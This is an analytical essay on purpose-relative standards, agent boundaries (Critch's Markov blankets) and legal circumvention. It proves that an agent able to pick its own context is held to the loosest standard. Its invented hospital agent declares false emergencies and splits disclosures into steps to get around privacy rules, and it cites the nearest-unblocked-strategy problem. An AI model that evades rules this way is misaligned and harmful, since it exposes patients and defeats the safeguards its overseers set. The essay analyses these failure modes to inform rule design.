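# Why an Agent That Can Choose Its Context Ends Up Under the Loosest Standard

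## Standards that depend on purpose

Many rules hold the same person to different standards depending on the person's purpose. An ambulance driver may go through a red light on an emergency call but not on the way home. A doctor may open an unconscious patient's file without asking, but usually needs consent to use it in a study. Each of these rules has a purpose-relative threshold, meaning that the cut-off between what it permits and what it forbids depends on the purpose.

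These thresholds work well enough when something other than the agent's own wishes decides which purpose applies. (An agent here is anything that chooses among acts, such as a person, a firm, or a piece of software.) But if an agent subject to the rule can also choose the purpose, and finds the rule a burden, it has a reason to choose the purpose with the loosest standard. How serious this problem is, and which limits on the choice would solve it, are questions for philosophy, statistics, and agent foundations (the study of what agents are and how they reason). Agent foundations also provides an unusually clear case to start from, the boundary between one agent and another.

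### Vague words and their cut-offs

A threshold is a point on a scale where a classification changes, such as the age of eighteen for adulthood in most countries. "Intrusion" also seems to have a scale, since one act can intrude more than another, but nobody can say where on it intrusion begins. On an otherwise empty train, a stranger who sits in another passenger's lap is intruding, while one who sits ten seats away is not. Yet moving the stranger one centimetre closer never seems to turn a case that isn't an intrusion into one that is. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small changes tolerance. Van Rooij explains in *Vagueness and linguistics* that they treat it as the mark of a vague expression.

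In *Vagueness and Grammar*, Kennedy associates the adjective "large" with a function that assigns every object a degree of size. An object x counts as large when LargenessOf(x) ≥ s, where s is the minimum degree that the context requires. Changing the context changes s but not the object's measured size, so the same apple can be large for an apple and small for a piece of luggage.

In *Vagueness as Indecision*, the philosopher John MacFarlane observes that the speaker largely settles the value of s and the hearers follow. He imagines a new worker at an apple-sorting plant, where large apples go to the supermarket and the rest become juice. The worker can see exactly how big each apple is, because the conveyor belt carries a millimetre grid, but can't tell from looking at the apples how big one must be to count as large there. The supervisor has to teach that. The standard can vary even for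 a fixed set of apples. With eleven on a table, a request for "the large one" picks out the biggest, while "the four large ones" picks out the four biggest, and both requests are acceptable.

MacFarlane thinks speakers usually have no exact cut-off in mind. Kennedy assumes that the context fixes a sharp cut-off whose position nobody knows precisely, but MacFarlane objects that a cut-off nobody knows cannot help people understand each other. Delia Graff Fara's rival theory, which ties the cut-off to what is significant to someone, faces a related objection. On MacFarlane's view, calling an apple large is a partial plan for using the word, and people leave the rest of the plan open because they expect to need the flexibility. For example, college admissions officers who want between 90 and 100 students would be foolish to announce a minimum test score before reading the files. Tolerance, on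 this view, is a sense that drawing a sharp line would normally be a bad idea. But if every apple must go into one of two crates, the supervisor can sensibly declare that 84 millimetres is large and 83 is not.

That last case matters most for rules. The dispute over what ordinary speakers have in mind is much less important once a legislator or an employer can publish a number as the cut-off. The linguistic distinction still applies, though. Facts about an act determine its place on the scale, and something else has to determine the cut-off.

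### Measuring a boundary

Agent boundaries illustrate both the usefulness and the limits of a good scale. An agent boundary separates a person or other system from its surroundings, and others are supposed to respect it. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) lists a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall and a national border. Some AI safety researchers hope to use the idea because teaching a machine all of human values looks very hard. Telling it to leave people's boundaries intact might be easier, if someone can define a boundary mathematically.

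The most developed attempt comes from Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of the world from another: for anyone who already knows the state of the blanket, news about the outside adds nothing to a prediction about the inside. To apply the idea to a living system, Critch divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts:

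- Vₜ, the viscera, meaning the interior of the system
- Aₜ, the active boundary, the features that mainly the viscera control, such as a person's movements and speech
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, the features that mainly the environment controls, such as what falls on the retina
- Eₜ, the environment, which is everything else

The blanket consists of A and P together. It is "directed" because influence has a proper way out, through A, and a proper way in, through P. It is "approximate" because some influence gets across by other routes, and two quantities measure how much:

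Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Eₜ₊₁, Pₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average amount of information an observer who already knows Z gains about X by learning Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. The subscript t + 1 marks the next moment. Agg combines the values from all moments into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

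Infiltration is how much the environment's present state helps an observer predict the system's next interior state and next action, beyond what the observer can predict from the system's own present state, including its perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, how much the interior adds to predictions of what happens outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer restatement of Critch's idea, connects exfiltration with privacy.

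An invented example illustrates the units. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at each step, and the result sets the system's interior directly, without passing through its perceptions. Infiltration is then one bit per step. If the interior copies the coin correctly only 89 percent of the time, infiltration falls to about half a bit. If the coin first shows up in P, where the system perceives it, and affects V only afterwards, infiltration is zero however strongly the system reacts, because influence that passes through perception doesn't count as infiltration.

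The measures leave some choices to their users, such as whether to report the average or the maximum. If only one bit leaks in every thousand steps, the average is 0.001 bits per step and the maximum is 1, so two people who agree on every fact can report very different figures for the same boundary. The result also depends on which histories of the world the observer considers likely. An unlocked house in an empty landscape has almost no infiltration, because nothing outside varies in a way that could affect the people inside. These are choices about the scale, which still gives a definite answer once people agree on them.

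### The missing cut-off

A boundary is perfect when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a proposal for finding agents in unlabelled data, Zarncke (2025) points out that all real boundaries leak and that they have to, since a completely sealed agent could not learn from its surroundings or cooperate with anyone. So a rule such as "do not cross boundaries" needs a threshold for how much leakage counts as a crossing.

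Critch provides none. The nearest thing is in the part of the definition about decisions. Critch treats a living system as following a decision rule, a function that takes the system's present state (V, A and P) and returns its next interior state and action. Because the function takes no input from E, it can describe the system perfectly only if nothing from outside reaches the interior directly, meaning that infiltration is zero. If the function describes the system fairly well over some period, then infiltration during that period "can't be too large". How large is too large depends on how good a description one wants, and Critch asks only that the error be small.

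Critch's definition of a boundary has to cover bacteria, families and nations, so it could not sensibly set one threshold in bits for all of them, and Critch set out to say what a boundary is before saying how to treat one. But the lack of a threshold matters for Critch's conjecture that respect for boundaries is a natural meeting point for very different agents, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everybody, whereas preferences are idiosyncratic. Such agents may well share a scale for measuring leakage, but two strangers could agree to the third decimal place on how much leaks across a boundary and still disagree about whether it is too much.

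Zarncke defines a cut-off, ε, as the most mutual information a boundary can let through and still count as a boundary, and proposes choosing the ε that gives the best predictions. That is reasonable for somebody who wants to find agents in numerical data. Somebody who wants to protect agents rather than predict them might have good reason to choose a different ε. In Zarncke's simulations, a strict test merged agents that shared resources into a single agent, so requiring very tight boundaries can mean that the agents one wanted to protect are no longer identified as separate agents.

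Applied proposals have the same gap. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has suggested that safety might follow if certain measurable features of the future, including boundary violations, all stay near zero, but this doesn't specify how near. In a comment on a 2024 dialogue about this programme, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a reader asked which toxins, and how much of them, one could feed another person before it became a boundary violation, giving as examples carbon dioxide from one's breath, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol. The reader could not think of one convincing rule that covered every case, but guessed that boundaries might settle on their own where only the preservation of life is at stake.

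Political philosophers knew of this difficulty long before anyone expressed it in bits. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1995) tests the principle that owners have an absolute right to control their land. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door plainly violates that right. But if the right is absolute, dimming the beam to the brightness of a flashlight makes no difference, and anyone who strikes a match trespasses on every property from which the flame is visible. Breathing out is also a trespass, since it sends carbon dioxide next door. Friedman applies the same argument to probability. Pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at somebody's head is coercion, but he asks whether the same is true when the chance is one in a million, or when a private plane might go off course and crash through a roof. The obvious fix is to forbid only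 significant violations, but Friedman asks who decides what is significant.

In a passage that Econlib (2014) reproduces, the philosopher Michael Huemer discusses Friedman's laser and finds it highly implausible that nature settles every detail of property rights. He sets out a moderate view on which the broad outline of those rights is natural, but convention or law must settle other aspects and details. On this view, using the laser would be wrong everywhere, but a town council would decide exactly how much light a neighbour must put up with.

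### Letting the purpose decide

Somebody has to supply the cut-off, but any single fixed figure seems to go wrong in some cases. A limit on ethanol low enough to protect a guest who is about to drive would forbid a second glass to one who is staying the night. Consent can also change the verdict, as when a patient agrees to surgery. The reason for caring about leakage, ethanol or light differs from case to case, and a cut-off chosen to suit the reason will lead to fewer mistakes than one that ignores it. The apple plant likewise sets its line at 84 millimetres because of what the supermarket wants.

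Standards that depend on purpose are also attractive for a practical reason, since laws and customs already contain thousands of cut-offs for particular purposes. The reader who asked about toxins noted that designers could build systems around the boundaries that existing law protects, without first working out the correct ones from theory.

Friedman worries that anyone can use this kind of flexibility. Once a right covers only what "really injures" its holder, a supporter of taxes can argue that taxes do not really injure anybody, since the benefits exceed the cost. This is a fair objection to a rule that leaves "significant" undefined and lets each side fill it in. The objection is weaker if the rule-maker writes down the purposes in advance and gives each one its own number. Such a rule is flexible across purposes and exact within each, so it seems to have the advantages of both.

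### Notation and an example

A little notation makes rules of this kind easier to handle. Let a be an act. Let c be a context, meaning the purpose and circumstances that fix which standard applies to the act. The score q(a) is how well the act does on whatever the rule cares about, such as the protection it gives another person. The standard s(c) is the minimum score that an act must reach in context c. The rule permits a in c when

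q(a) ≥ s(c).

This has the same form as Kennedy's condition for "large", with q in place of the measurement of size and s as the cut-off. The context appears only on the right-hand side, so changing it changes only what the rule requires, and a lower standard is looser. For example, sending a patient's file to a stranger exposes the patient to the same degree whether the sender calls it research or an emergency.

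Rules about boundaries often set a maximum instead of a minimum, for instance on leakage. If ℓ(a) is the leakage that act a causes and u(c) is the limit in context c, the rule permits a when ℓ(a) ≤ u(c). Multiplying both sides by −1 gives the first form, q(a) ≥ s(c), with q(a) = −ℓ(a) and s(c) = −u(c). The only change is that the loosest standard is now the highest limit rather than the lowest minimum.

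In an invented example, an agent handles private medical records for a hospital. Every action it can take with a record has a protection score from 0 (the patient is completely exposed) to 100 (nothing is revealed to anyone). The hospital's rule sets three standards.

| Context c | Standard s(c) | Reason for setting it there |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 80 | A study rarely needs to know who the patients are |
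| Routine service | 60 | Staff who book and bill need names, but not whole histories |
| Emergency | 20 | A doctor may need the full file within seconds |

An act that scores 70 is therefore permissible in routine service and in an emergency, but not in research. An act that scores 50 is permissible only in an emergency. Each threshold suits its purpose, and a hospital that replaced all three with a single figure would either slow its emergency room or put its research subjects at risk.

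Removing names takes time, approvals cause delay, and a well-protected record is less useful for the agent's task. Every additional point of protection therefore burdens the agent, while the benefit goes to the patients. The agent begins in the research context, where the rule requires a score of at least 80.

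## Why the loosest standard within reach becomes the real one

Suppose the hospital lets the agent fill in the purpose of each request. The agent writes "research", "routine service" or "emergency" before it accesses a record, and the software applies the matching standard. These three contexts form R, the set of contexts the agent can reach. In other settings, an agent might reach a context by bringing about the circumstances that define it, or by choosing who judges the act. The proof covers all these cases because it uses only R and the standard s(c) of each context c in R.

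### The proof

Assume for now that R is finite, so that at least one context in it has the lowest standard. Call that standard m:

m = min s(c), taken over every c in R.

The first claim is about permission: some context in R permits act a exactly when q(a) ≥ m.

Suppose that a context c in R permits a. Then q(a) ≥ s(c) ≥ m, since m is the lowest standard in R. Conversely, suppose that q(a) ≥ m. Some context c* in R has s(c*) = m, so q(a) ≥ s(c*), and c* permits a.

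The second claim, about choice, brings in the agent's goal. Let U(a) measure how well act a serves that goal, and suppose that U does not depend on the context. An optimizer is an agent that picks whichever available option scores highest by its own goal. It can search through every pair of an act and a context, discard the pairs that the rule forbids, and take the pair with the highest U(a). By the claim about permission, the acts in the remaining pairs are exactly those with q(a) ≥ m. Since U depends only on the act, this search has the same winner (or tied winners) as a search over acts alone under the single requirement q(a) ≥ m. The agent therefore acts as it would if the rule-maker had set m as the only standard.

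In the records example the standards are 80, 60 and 20, so m = 20. Suppose the agent has an act available at every score and loses one unit of U for each point of protection, so U(a) = 100 − q(a). When it is confined to the research context, it picks an act that scores 80 and gets a U of 20. When it can choose the context, it declares an emergency, picks an act that scores 20 and gets a U of 80. The patients lose 60 points of protection even though none of the three standards has changed.

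The most similar published argument comes from legal theory. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, model a legal system as a function that takes the set of options open to a person and returns the legal ones, so whether an option is legal can depend on the alternatives. For example, killing an attacker is illegal for a person who can escape but legal for one who would otherwise die, so someone who wants to kill the attacker has a reason to remove the escape route first. In the version of their model closest to the hospital's rule, a person picks one set of options from a menu and then picks a legal option within that set. A person can evade the law if some option is illegal in one set on the menu and legal in another. Katz and Sandroni prove that a law prevents this if and only if it is "strict", meaning that each option is either always legal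 or always illegal, regardless of the alternatives or how they arose.

If an agent can reach one context with a standard of 60 and another with a standard of 20, any act that scores at least 20 but less than 60 makes the rule open to evasion. The theorem shows only whether evasion is possible, so a law counts as open to evasion even if nobody would want to take the one option that changes status. By contrast, m also measures how far the requirement falls. The result also depends on the menu. If the menu holds only one set of options, every law passes the test, because there is nothing to switch to. So one person may be able to evade a law that another person, with fewer contexts in reach, cannot.

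### What the proof needs

An agent can exploit a looser standard only if it controls the context. *Normative active inference* (2025) describes a simulation in which it doesn't. The simulated driver may not cross a solid line to change lanes, except to give way in an emergency. When the driver hears a siren, it infers that there is an emergency and crosses confidently. Since the driver cannot set off the siren, R contains only one context at any moment and m is the standard of that context, so the driver can't exploit the exception. If it had a siren of its own, the solid line would no longer constrain it.

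The agent must also use its control to serve its goal. *Hierarchical planning*, a post on modeling human plans, describes agents that break a large aim into smaller ones, as a shopper goes from "get groceries" to "bike to the supermarket" to "put on my shoes". The post uses "context" to mean the model of the world behind each stage of planning, rather than a purpose that fixes a standard, but the idea still applies. A learned transition function determines the next stage, so the agent doesn't search all the stages for the one that best suits its goal. In the post's example, an agent that aims to "do good things" moves on to selecting a cause, then to curing malaria, without looking for the easiest thing that qualifies as good. An agent that came by its purposes this way might never visit the loosest context in R, even if nothing stopped it. That is not much protection, since the post acknowledges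 that optimization can hide in the learned transitions. Training that rewarded fast results might teach an agent to move into loose contexts without planning to.

Another premise is that the agent's goal does not depend on context. If declaring an emergency brings the agent paperwork or embarrassment, its best choice may be to act in routine service. The claim about permission still holds, so the agent is allowed to act at 20, but it no longer wants to.

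The argument also assumes that the agent can perform the same act, with the same score, in the new context. Suppose that opening a certain file scores 65 at a quiet billing desk but only 15 in an emergency room where six people can see the screen. The act passes the routine-service standard of 60 but fails the emergency standard of 20. When scores vary like this, the rule permits act a in context c if q(a, c) ≥ s(c), and the agent should look for the context with the largest margin, q(a, c) − s(c), which may not have the lowest standard. Some context in R permits the act exactly when the largest margin in R is at least zero.

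The agent can lose options it has no interest in and still do what it wants. A person who wants to kill an attacker deliberately gives up the option of escaping. A close substitute for the desired act may also be enough. As Katz and Sandroni point out, many American states forbid a corporation to reimburse an officer whom a court has held liable for breaching duties to the corporation, yet often allow it to buy insurance that covers the same liability. Insurance is not identical to reimbursement, but the premiums can come close to what the insurer pays out.

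The last premise is that the strict standard forbids what the agent would most like to do. If the agent's favourite act scores 85, the agent will do it in any context, and access to the emergency standard changes nothing. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why an AI system that needed a restriction is unlikely to prefer an act that the strict standard allows. The behaviour its programmers banned was probably valuable by the system's own measure, so under the ban the system will often choose the closest behaviour still allowed.

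People who use medical records don't always fit this pattern. Australia's national system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict who can see their files and lets health workers override the restrictions in an emergency. ANAO, the national audit office, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 instances in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1 percent of all access to the system. The patient had set restrictions in only 8.2 percent of instances. In the rest, the user gained nothing from the looser standard, and the auditors concluded that staff needed more training. The privacy regulator, OAIC, later surveyed general practices and pharmacies that had used the override. Its report, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, found that more than 63 percent of respondents chose no reason that matched the emergency provision, but only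 5 percent gave no reason that the law authorised. Many said that the patient had consented. The regulator warned that respondents might be underreporting misuse, since 65 percent seemed unaware that their organisation had used the override. Still, most of this looks more like confusion than a search for the loosest standard, as one would expect when the strict standard seldom blocked anyone.

Elsewhere the exception seems to have become the ordinary route. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions and found that staff used them too often and too widely to count as exceptions. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising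 themselves. Both findings fit the proof, but they don't show why staff bypassed the ordinary rules. Rostad and Edsberg could not check the logs for misuse, because they were huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. They treated the informative reasons as evidence of needs that the ordinary rules ought to meet.

### Adding contexts

Giving the agent more contexts can lower the effective standard but never raise it. If R′ contains every context in R and perhaps some others, then the lowest standard in R is still available in R′, so the minimum over R′ is at most m. If the hospital adds an "audit" context with a standard of 95, m stays at 20. If it adds a "disaster" context with a standard of 5, m drops to 5. A rule-maker therefore can't raise the effective standard by adding stricter contexts while the old ones remain within reach.

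In economics, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analyses public goods that follow the same arithmetic, where the amount available to everyone is the smallest amount any one person provides. If each household on an island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how much protection everyone has, however high the others are.

R can also grow without any change to the rule. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes programmers who try to stop an AI from giving people heroin to make them happy. They penalise giving people drugs they have not chosen to take, and the AI starts planning an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise persuasion too, which seems to work until the AI becomes more intelligent and notices that it could alter human brains. The AI in this story finds new acts, but a more capable agent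 can similarly find new contexts, such as a forgotten exemption or an unusually lenient reviewer. The hospital's rule might have an effective standard of 60 for an agent that has never thought of declaring an emergency, and 20 for a more capable successor that has.

An infinite R may have no lowest standard. For example, a rule might loosen as a deadline approaches, so that the standard is 20 + t when t minutes are left. The agent can act at any moment before the deadline but not at the deadline, so t is always greater than zero. Whichever moment it picks, a later one has a looser standard. The standards get arbitrarily close to 20 without reaching it. Mathematicians call 20 their infimum, the highest number that none of them falls below.

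The claim about permission then needs a strict inequality, so that some context permits a exactly when q(a) > 20. An act that scores 20.01 passes if the agent waits until 0.01 minutes remain, but an act that scores exactly 20 never passes. There may also be no best act. If the agent has an act at every score and prefers less protection, then for any act that passes, a slightly less protective one would pass slightly later. An agent with finitely many acts still has a best one. If the standards in R fell without limit, every act would pass in some context, so there would be no effective standard.

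### Agents that settle for enough

Some agents settle for a good enough option rather than looking for the best one. Suppose the records agent accepts any act whose U is at least 40. In research, the highest U it can get is 20, so it looks elsewhere. If it tries routine service next, it finds an act that scores 60 and has a U of exactly 40, and it stops looking.

This agent has the same permissions as an optimizer, because permission doesn't depend on the agent's goal. It stays at 60 because of its modest target and the order in which it searched. If it had tried the emergency context first, it might have accepted an act with any score from 20 to 60. If its target rises from 40 to 41, routine service is no longer good enough. So it would be a mistake for a hospital that has seen nothing below 60 for years to credit the rule, when the record reflects its agent's target and search order.

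### Several requirements at once

Many rules set more than one requirement, so there may be no single loosest context. Suppose context A requires a privacy score of 20 and a consent score of 80, while context B requires 80 for privacy and 20 for consent. Context A might let outside contractors see named files if the patients have signed a form. Context B might allow analysis of files that somebody already holds, with little consent, as long as the analysis reveals almost nothing to anyone new.

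Suppose the agent sends files with patients' names to an outside firm for a study the patients never agreed to, and this act scores 20 on both consent and privacy. A bars it because it lacks consent, and B bars it because it lacks privacy. Choosing between A and B doesn't help, because the agent must meet both requirements of whichever context it chooses. Even an act that scores 50 on both measures fails in each context.

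But the agent may be able to split the act into two steps. It first sends the named files to a billing firm, with signed consent for billing. That step scores 20 on privacy and 80 on consent, so it passes in A. The firm then analyses those files for the study that nobody agreed to. This step scores 80 on privacy, because it reveals nothing to anyone new, and 20 on consent, so it passes in B. An outside firm has now used named files for an unauthorised study, which both contexts barred.

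How far dividing an act can lower the standard depends on how the scores of the parts combine. Suppose the whole act scores as badly on each requirement as its worst part. Let mᵢ be the lowest standard that any context in R sets for requirement i. Division can't take the whole act's score on i below mᵢ, because each part must meet the standard for i in its own context, and that standard is at least mᵢ. But suppose the agent can split the act into parts that are each weak on only one requirement, and can have each part judged in a context that sets the lowest standard for that requirement and whose other standards the part meets. Then the whole act can score as low as mᵢ on every requirement at once. In the example, the effective standard becomes 20 for privacy and 20 for consent, a combination that appears nowhere in the rule.

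The problem is worse when harms add up. If a rule allows one bit of leakage per disclosure, an agent can leak ten bits over ten disclosures without changing context. Katz and Sandroni mention an American rule that addresses the same problem with money by prohibiting people from breaking a transaction into artificially small units to avoid reporting it.

One step of a plan can also create the context for the next. Katz and Sandroni describe a property owner who may not use deadly force against a robber when milder force would do. The owner resists with milder force, the robber responds by threatening serious harm, and the owner may now kill him. Each step is legal, although killing the robber at the outset would not have been. They call this resequencing and prove that a law is open to it exactly when someone can make an illegal option legal by adding or removing other options.

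Dividing a plan can get it past a rule that applies to each part separately, as with the billing scheme. A rule that applies to the whole plan can stop the scheme, but someone then has to decide where a plan begins and ends. Finkelstein and Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, ask how the parts of a plan relate to its overall aim. Christopher, in *The Contrived Defense and Deterrent Threat Doctrines*, asks whether the status of the parts determines the status of the whole or the reverse.

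### If every standard is right

One could reply that nothing has gone wrong. If 20 is the right standard for emergencies, then an act that scores 20 in an emergency is acceptable, however the emergency came about.

Criminal lawyers have argued over a similar point for decades. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a schemer who wants to burn an enemy's farm and starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that the farm can be burned as a firebreak. Robinson thinks burning the farm is then justified, because the town needs a firebreak whoever started the fire. If the law denied the schemer a defence, the schemer would have less reason to save the town, and the farmer could lawfully get in the way. It would also be odd if two people setting fire to the same field side by side had different legal positions. Robinson would instead punish the schemer for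 starting the forest fire, taking into account what the schemer intended at that time. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, goes further and finds no theoretical problem, since a person can be culpable at one time and blameless at a later one. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most theorists take a view like Robinson's, while the criminal law mostly denies the defence.

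Robinson and Alexander are persuasive about the later act, but their approach gives a satisfactory result overall only if a rule also covers the earlier act that changed the context. Such a rule exists for starting a forest fire, which is already a crime, but often there is none. Robinson quotes an 1879 Kentucky case about a man who killed someone in a hotel and said that a sleep disorder made him violent when woken. The court thought that if this was true, and he knew it, he deserved some punishment for going to sleep in a public room with a deadly weapon, but it knew "no law under which he can be punished". The hospital's rule has the same gap, because it sets a standard for each act in each context but none for choosing the context.

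Criminal law normally judges a single moment or a short series of acts. Jahangir, Child and Crombag argue in *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences* that if courts never looked further back, defendants could manipulate the rules to their advantage.

The objection is also wrong about what it means for a standard to be right. The hospital judged 20 to be right once there is an emergency, and it had in mind patients who arrive by ambulance. It doesn't follow that an agent should be free to use 20 whenever 80 is inconvenient. If the agent can always declare an emergency, deleting the research and routine rows from the hospital's table would change nothing about what the agent may do. Each standard may be right for cases the agent didn't choose, but the hospital wrote 80 for research and must have meant that number to have some effect.

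Unintended permissions of this kind don't require a badly drafted rule. Katz's earlier essay *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. A land dispute in Katz and Sandroni's paper shows how sensible principles can combine badly. A fraudulent owner sells the same land three times. The first buyer never records the purchase. The second records despite knowing about the first sale, and the third records later, without knowing about the first sale. In two-party disputes, the first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith; the second beats the third, who recorded later; and the third beats the first, who never recorded. Suppose the first buyer wins if all three go to court. That buyer would lose to the third alone but can win by bringing in the second.

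Katz and Sandroni doubt that any compelling principle forbids the first buyer to do this, and their objection has some force. The law has no settled ranking of the three buyers, so the manoeuvre doesn't defeat one. Rule-makers also sometimes welcome a change of context, as when a tax break persuades somebody to give to charity. And a law that nobody could evade would be harsh. Katz and Sandroni imagine a criminal who threatens to reveal embarrassing secrets unless the victim opens a safe. The victim destroys the key, and the criminal becomes violent. Killing the criminal was illegal while the only threat was embarrassment, so under such a law it stays illegal, however badly the criminal is about to hurt the victim.

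## Whose purpose sets the standard

A request for one of the hospital's files can involve several people with different purposes. A research group wants the file for a study, the privacy officer reviewing the request wants to clear a backlog before the weekend, and the patient wants a second opinion from a specialist. The hospital could base the standard on the purpose of the research group (the actor), the privacy officer (the judge) or the patient (the affected party), or on several of these purposes together.

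The loosest standard takes over only when the actor controls the context, so a rule-maker might hope to solve the problem just by choosing whose purpose sets the standard. Philosophers of language and of knowledge have argued about nearly the same choice, because the cut-offs for words such as "expensive" and "know" also seem to depend on someone's interests.

### Significant to whom?

Delia Graff Fara proposes one theory of this kind in *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000). She takes "That car is expensive" to mean that the car costs significantly more than is typical. The typical cost is one kind of norm, but there are others. Before a party for more than a hundred guests, a friend can open the host's refrigerator and truthfully remark that it holds a lot of beer, even though the guests will need more. The friend is comparing the amount with what refrigerators usually hold. When we say that a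 supermarket has a lot of milk, we compare the amount with what its customers will want that day, not with what other supermarkets have.

Whether a difference from the norm is significant depends partly on its size and partly on somebody's interests. Graff imagines a child who sees a few grains of coffee fall from a scoop and wonders why nobody replaces them. The two amounts differ, but they are the same for present purposes, because telling them apart would take more effort than it was worth. Interests therefore help set the cut-off for words like "expensive". A car is expensive if it costs at least n + d, where n is the norm and d is the smallest significant difference. If a typical car costs $30,000, the cut-off is $30,500 for a buyer who finds any difference below $500 trivial, and $50,000 for a buyer who finds any difference below $20,000 trivial.

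Graff calls the question of whose interests count delicate and tries to set it aside, though she also writes that any use of "significant" requires an answer to the question "significant to whom?" Setting it aside is reasonable in a theory of vagueness, because she wants to explain why nobody can find the cut-off, and that puzzle arises no matter whose interests count.

A rule has to specify whose purpose sets its standard. Suppose a company requires approval for any expensive purchase. If "expensive" means significant to the employee, a rich or careless employee never needs approval, even though the company pays. Similarly, the records agent gains nothing from protection, so by its own interests, telling a careful disclosure from a careless one is never worth the effort, and no loss of protection is significant. This agent wouldn't need to declare a false purpose to get a loose standard,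 because its real purpose would already set one.

People also have some say over what their interests are. Stalnaker (2018), in *Diagnosing Sorites arguments*, concludes that applying an interest-relative word correctly is partly a matter of decision. He discusses Graff's example of a collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange paintings in another. She receives a painting that shades gradually from red to orange and decides to cut it in two. She has some freedom over where to cut, but the paintings already on the walls limit her choice, because anything redder than a painting in the red room must also be red.

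Past decisions can limit an agent in the same way. If the hospital has already refused a research disclosure that scored 75, the agent can't treat a score of 70 as good enough for research without contradicting that refusal. But it can still call its next request something other than research.

### When nobody objects

Standards can also move because of what people say. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score at each moment determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls has made a mistake, and the walk doesn't turn three balls into four. In conversation, however, the score tends to change to make whatever somebody has just said acceptable, which Lewis calls accommodation.

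"France is hexagonal" is true enough for only some conversations. If a speaker says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards of precision fall far enough for that claim to count as true, and France then counts as hexagonal too. A speaker who denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out how it differs from a boot raises the standards again.

Lewis observes that standards of precision rise more easily than they fall. Peter Unger had argued that hardly anything is flat, since one can nearly always find something flatter. Lewis replies that Unger has raised the standard, and that a pavement called flat before Unger spoke really was flat by the standard then in force. If standards for permission had the same asymmetry, an agent would find it harder to argue for looser standards than others would to argue for stricter ones. That would be some protection, but it requires a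 listener who might object, and software that accepts whatever the agent types into the purpose field never objects.

Lewis's account of permission contains a stronger safeguard. In his example, a master controls what a slave may do. If the master says an act is permissible, the boundary of the permissible moves to make this true. The rule covers only what the master says to the slave, so the slave can't make an act permissible by calling it permissible. The hospital would have a similar safeguard if only its staff could declare an emergency. It gave the agent the master's power to move the boundary when it let the agent fill in the purpose field.

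The judge's purpose is therefore a better candidate than the actor's, but judges have interests of their own. A privacy officer with a backlog would like to approve requests quickly, and may treat only large losses of protection as significant. The agent doesn't control how busy the officers are, but it may control which of them sees the request. If three officers apply standards of 75, 60 and 35 on a given afternoon, an agent that can choose among them is effectively held to the standard of 35.

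### Knowing more by caring less

Knowledge seems to have a threshold too, since a true belief needs enough evidence to count as knowledge. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticised Graff's theory of vagueness, but two years later he defended the view that knowledge depends on interests in a similar way. As Russell and Doris (2008), in *Knowledge by indifference*, describe his thesis, the more it matters to a person whether something is true, the more justification that person needs to know it.

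Weatherson's survey of the dispute, *Interest-Relative Invariantism* (2017), adapts an example from Angel Pinillos. Two students, Ankita and Bojan, have written identical essays with no typos, and each has checked twice with the same dictionary. A typo would hardly matter to Ankita, who already has a place in graduate school, but Bojan would lose a scholarship over one. Intuitively, Ankita knows that her essay has no typos, while Bojan has to check again before he knows. This intuition is shaky, though, because experimental subjects also say that somebody in Bojan's position has to check more times before he *guesses* that there are no typos.

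Weatherson puts more weight on the argument that a person who knows something can take it for granted when deciding what to do. *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* (Weatherson 2011) describes Zeno, who is walking to a bookshop and whose evidence makes it about 95 percent likely that he has the right corner. With an old phone, he could check only by paying a dollar for directory assistance, so it is sensible to just walk there. With a new phone, he could check a map at almost no cost, so he should. But checking would be pointless if he already knew where the shop was. Weatherson concludes that Zeno knows with the old phone and doesn't know with the new one, although his evidence is the same and he has, if anything, less at stake. On this version of the theory, whether a person knows something depends on the odds rather than the stakes.

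A little arithmetic makes the threshold explicit. Let p be the probability that Zeno is right, w the cost to him of walking to the wrong corner, and k the cost of checking first. Walking without checking is worthwhile when the expected loss, (1 − p)w, is less than k, which means

p > 1 − k/w.

Suppose a wasted walk is as bad for Zeno as losing two dollars. If checking costs a dollar, p has to exceed 0.5. If checking costs five cents, p has to exceed 0.975, so Zeno's 0.95 is no longer enough. This rule has almost the same form as the hospital's, with the strength of the evidence as the score and Zeno's situation as the context that sets the standard.

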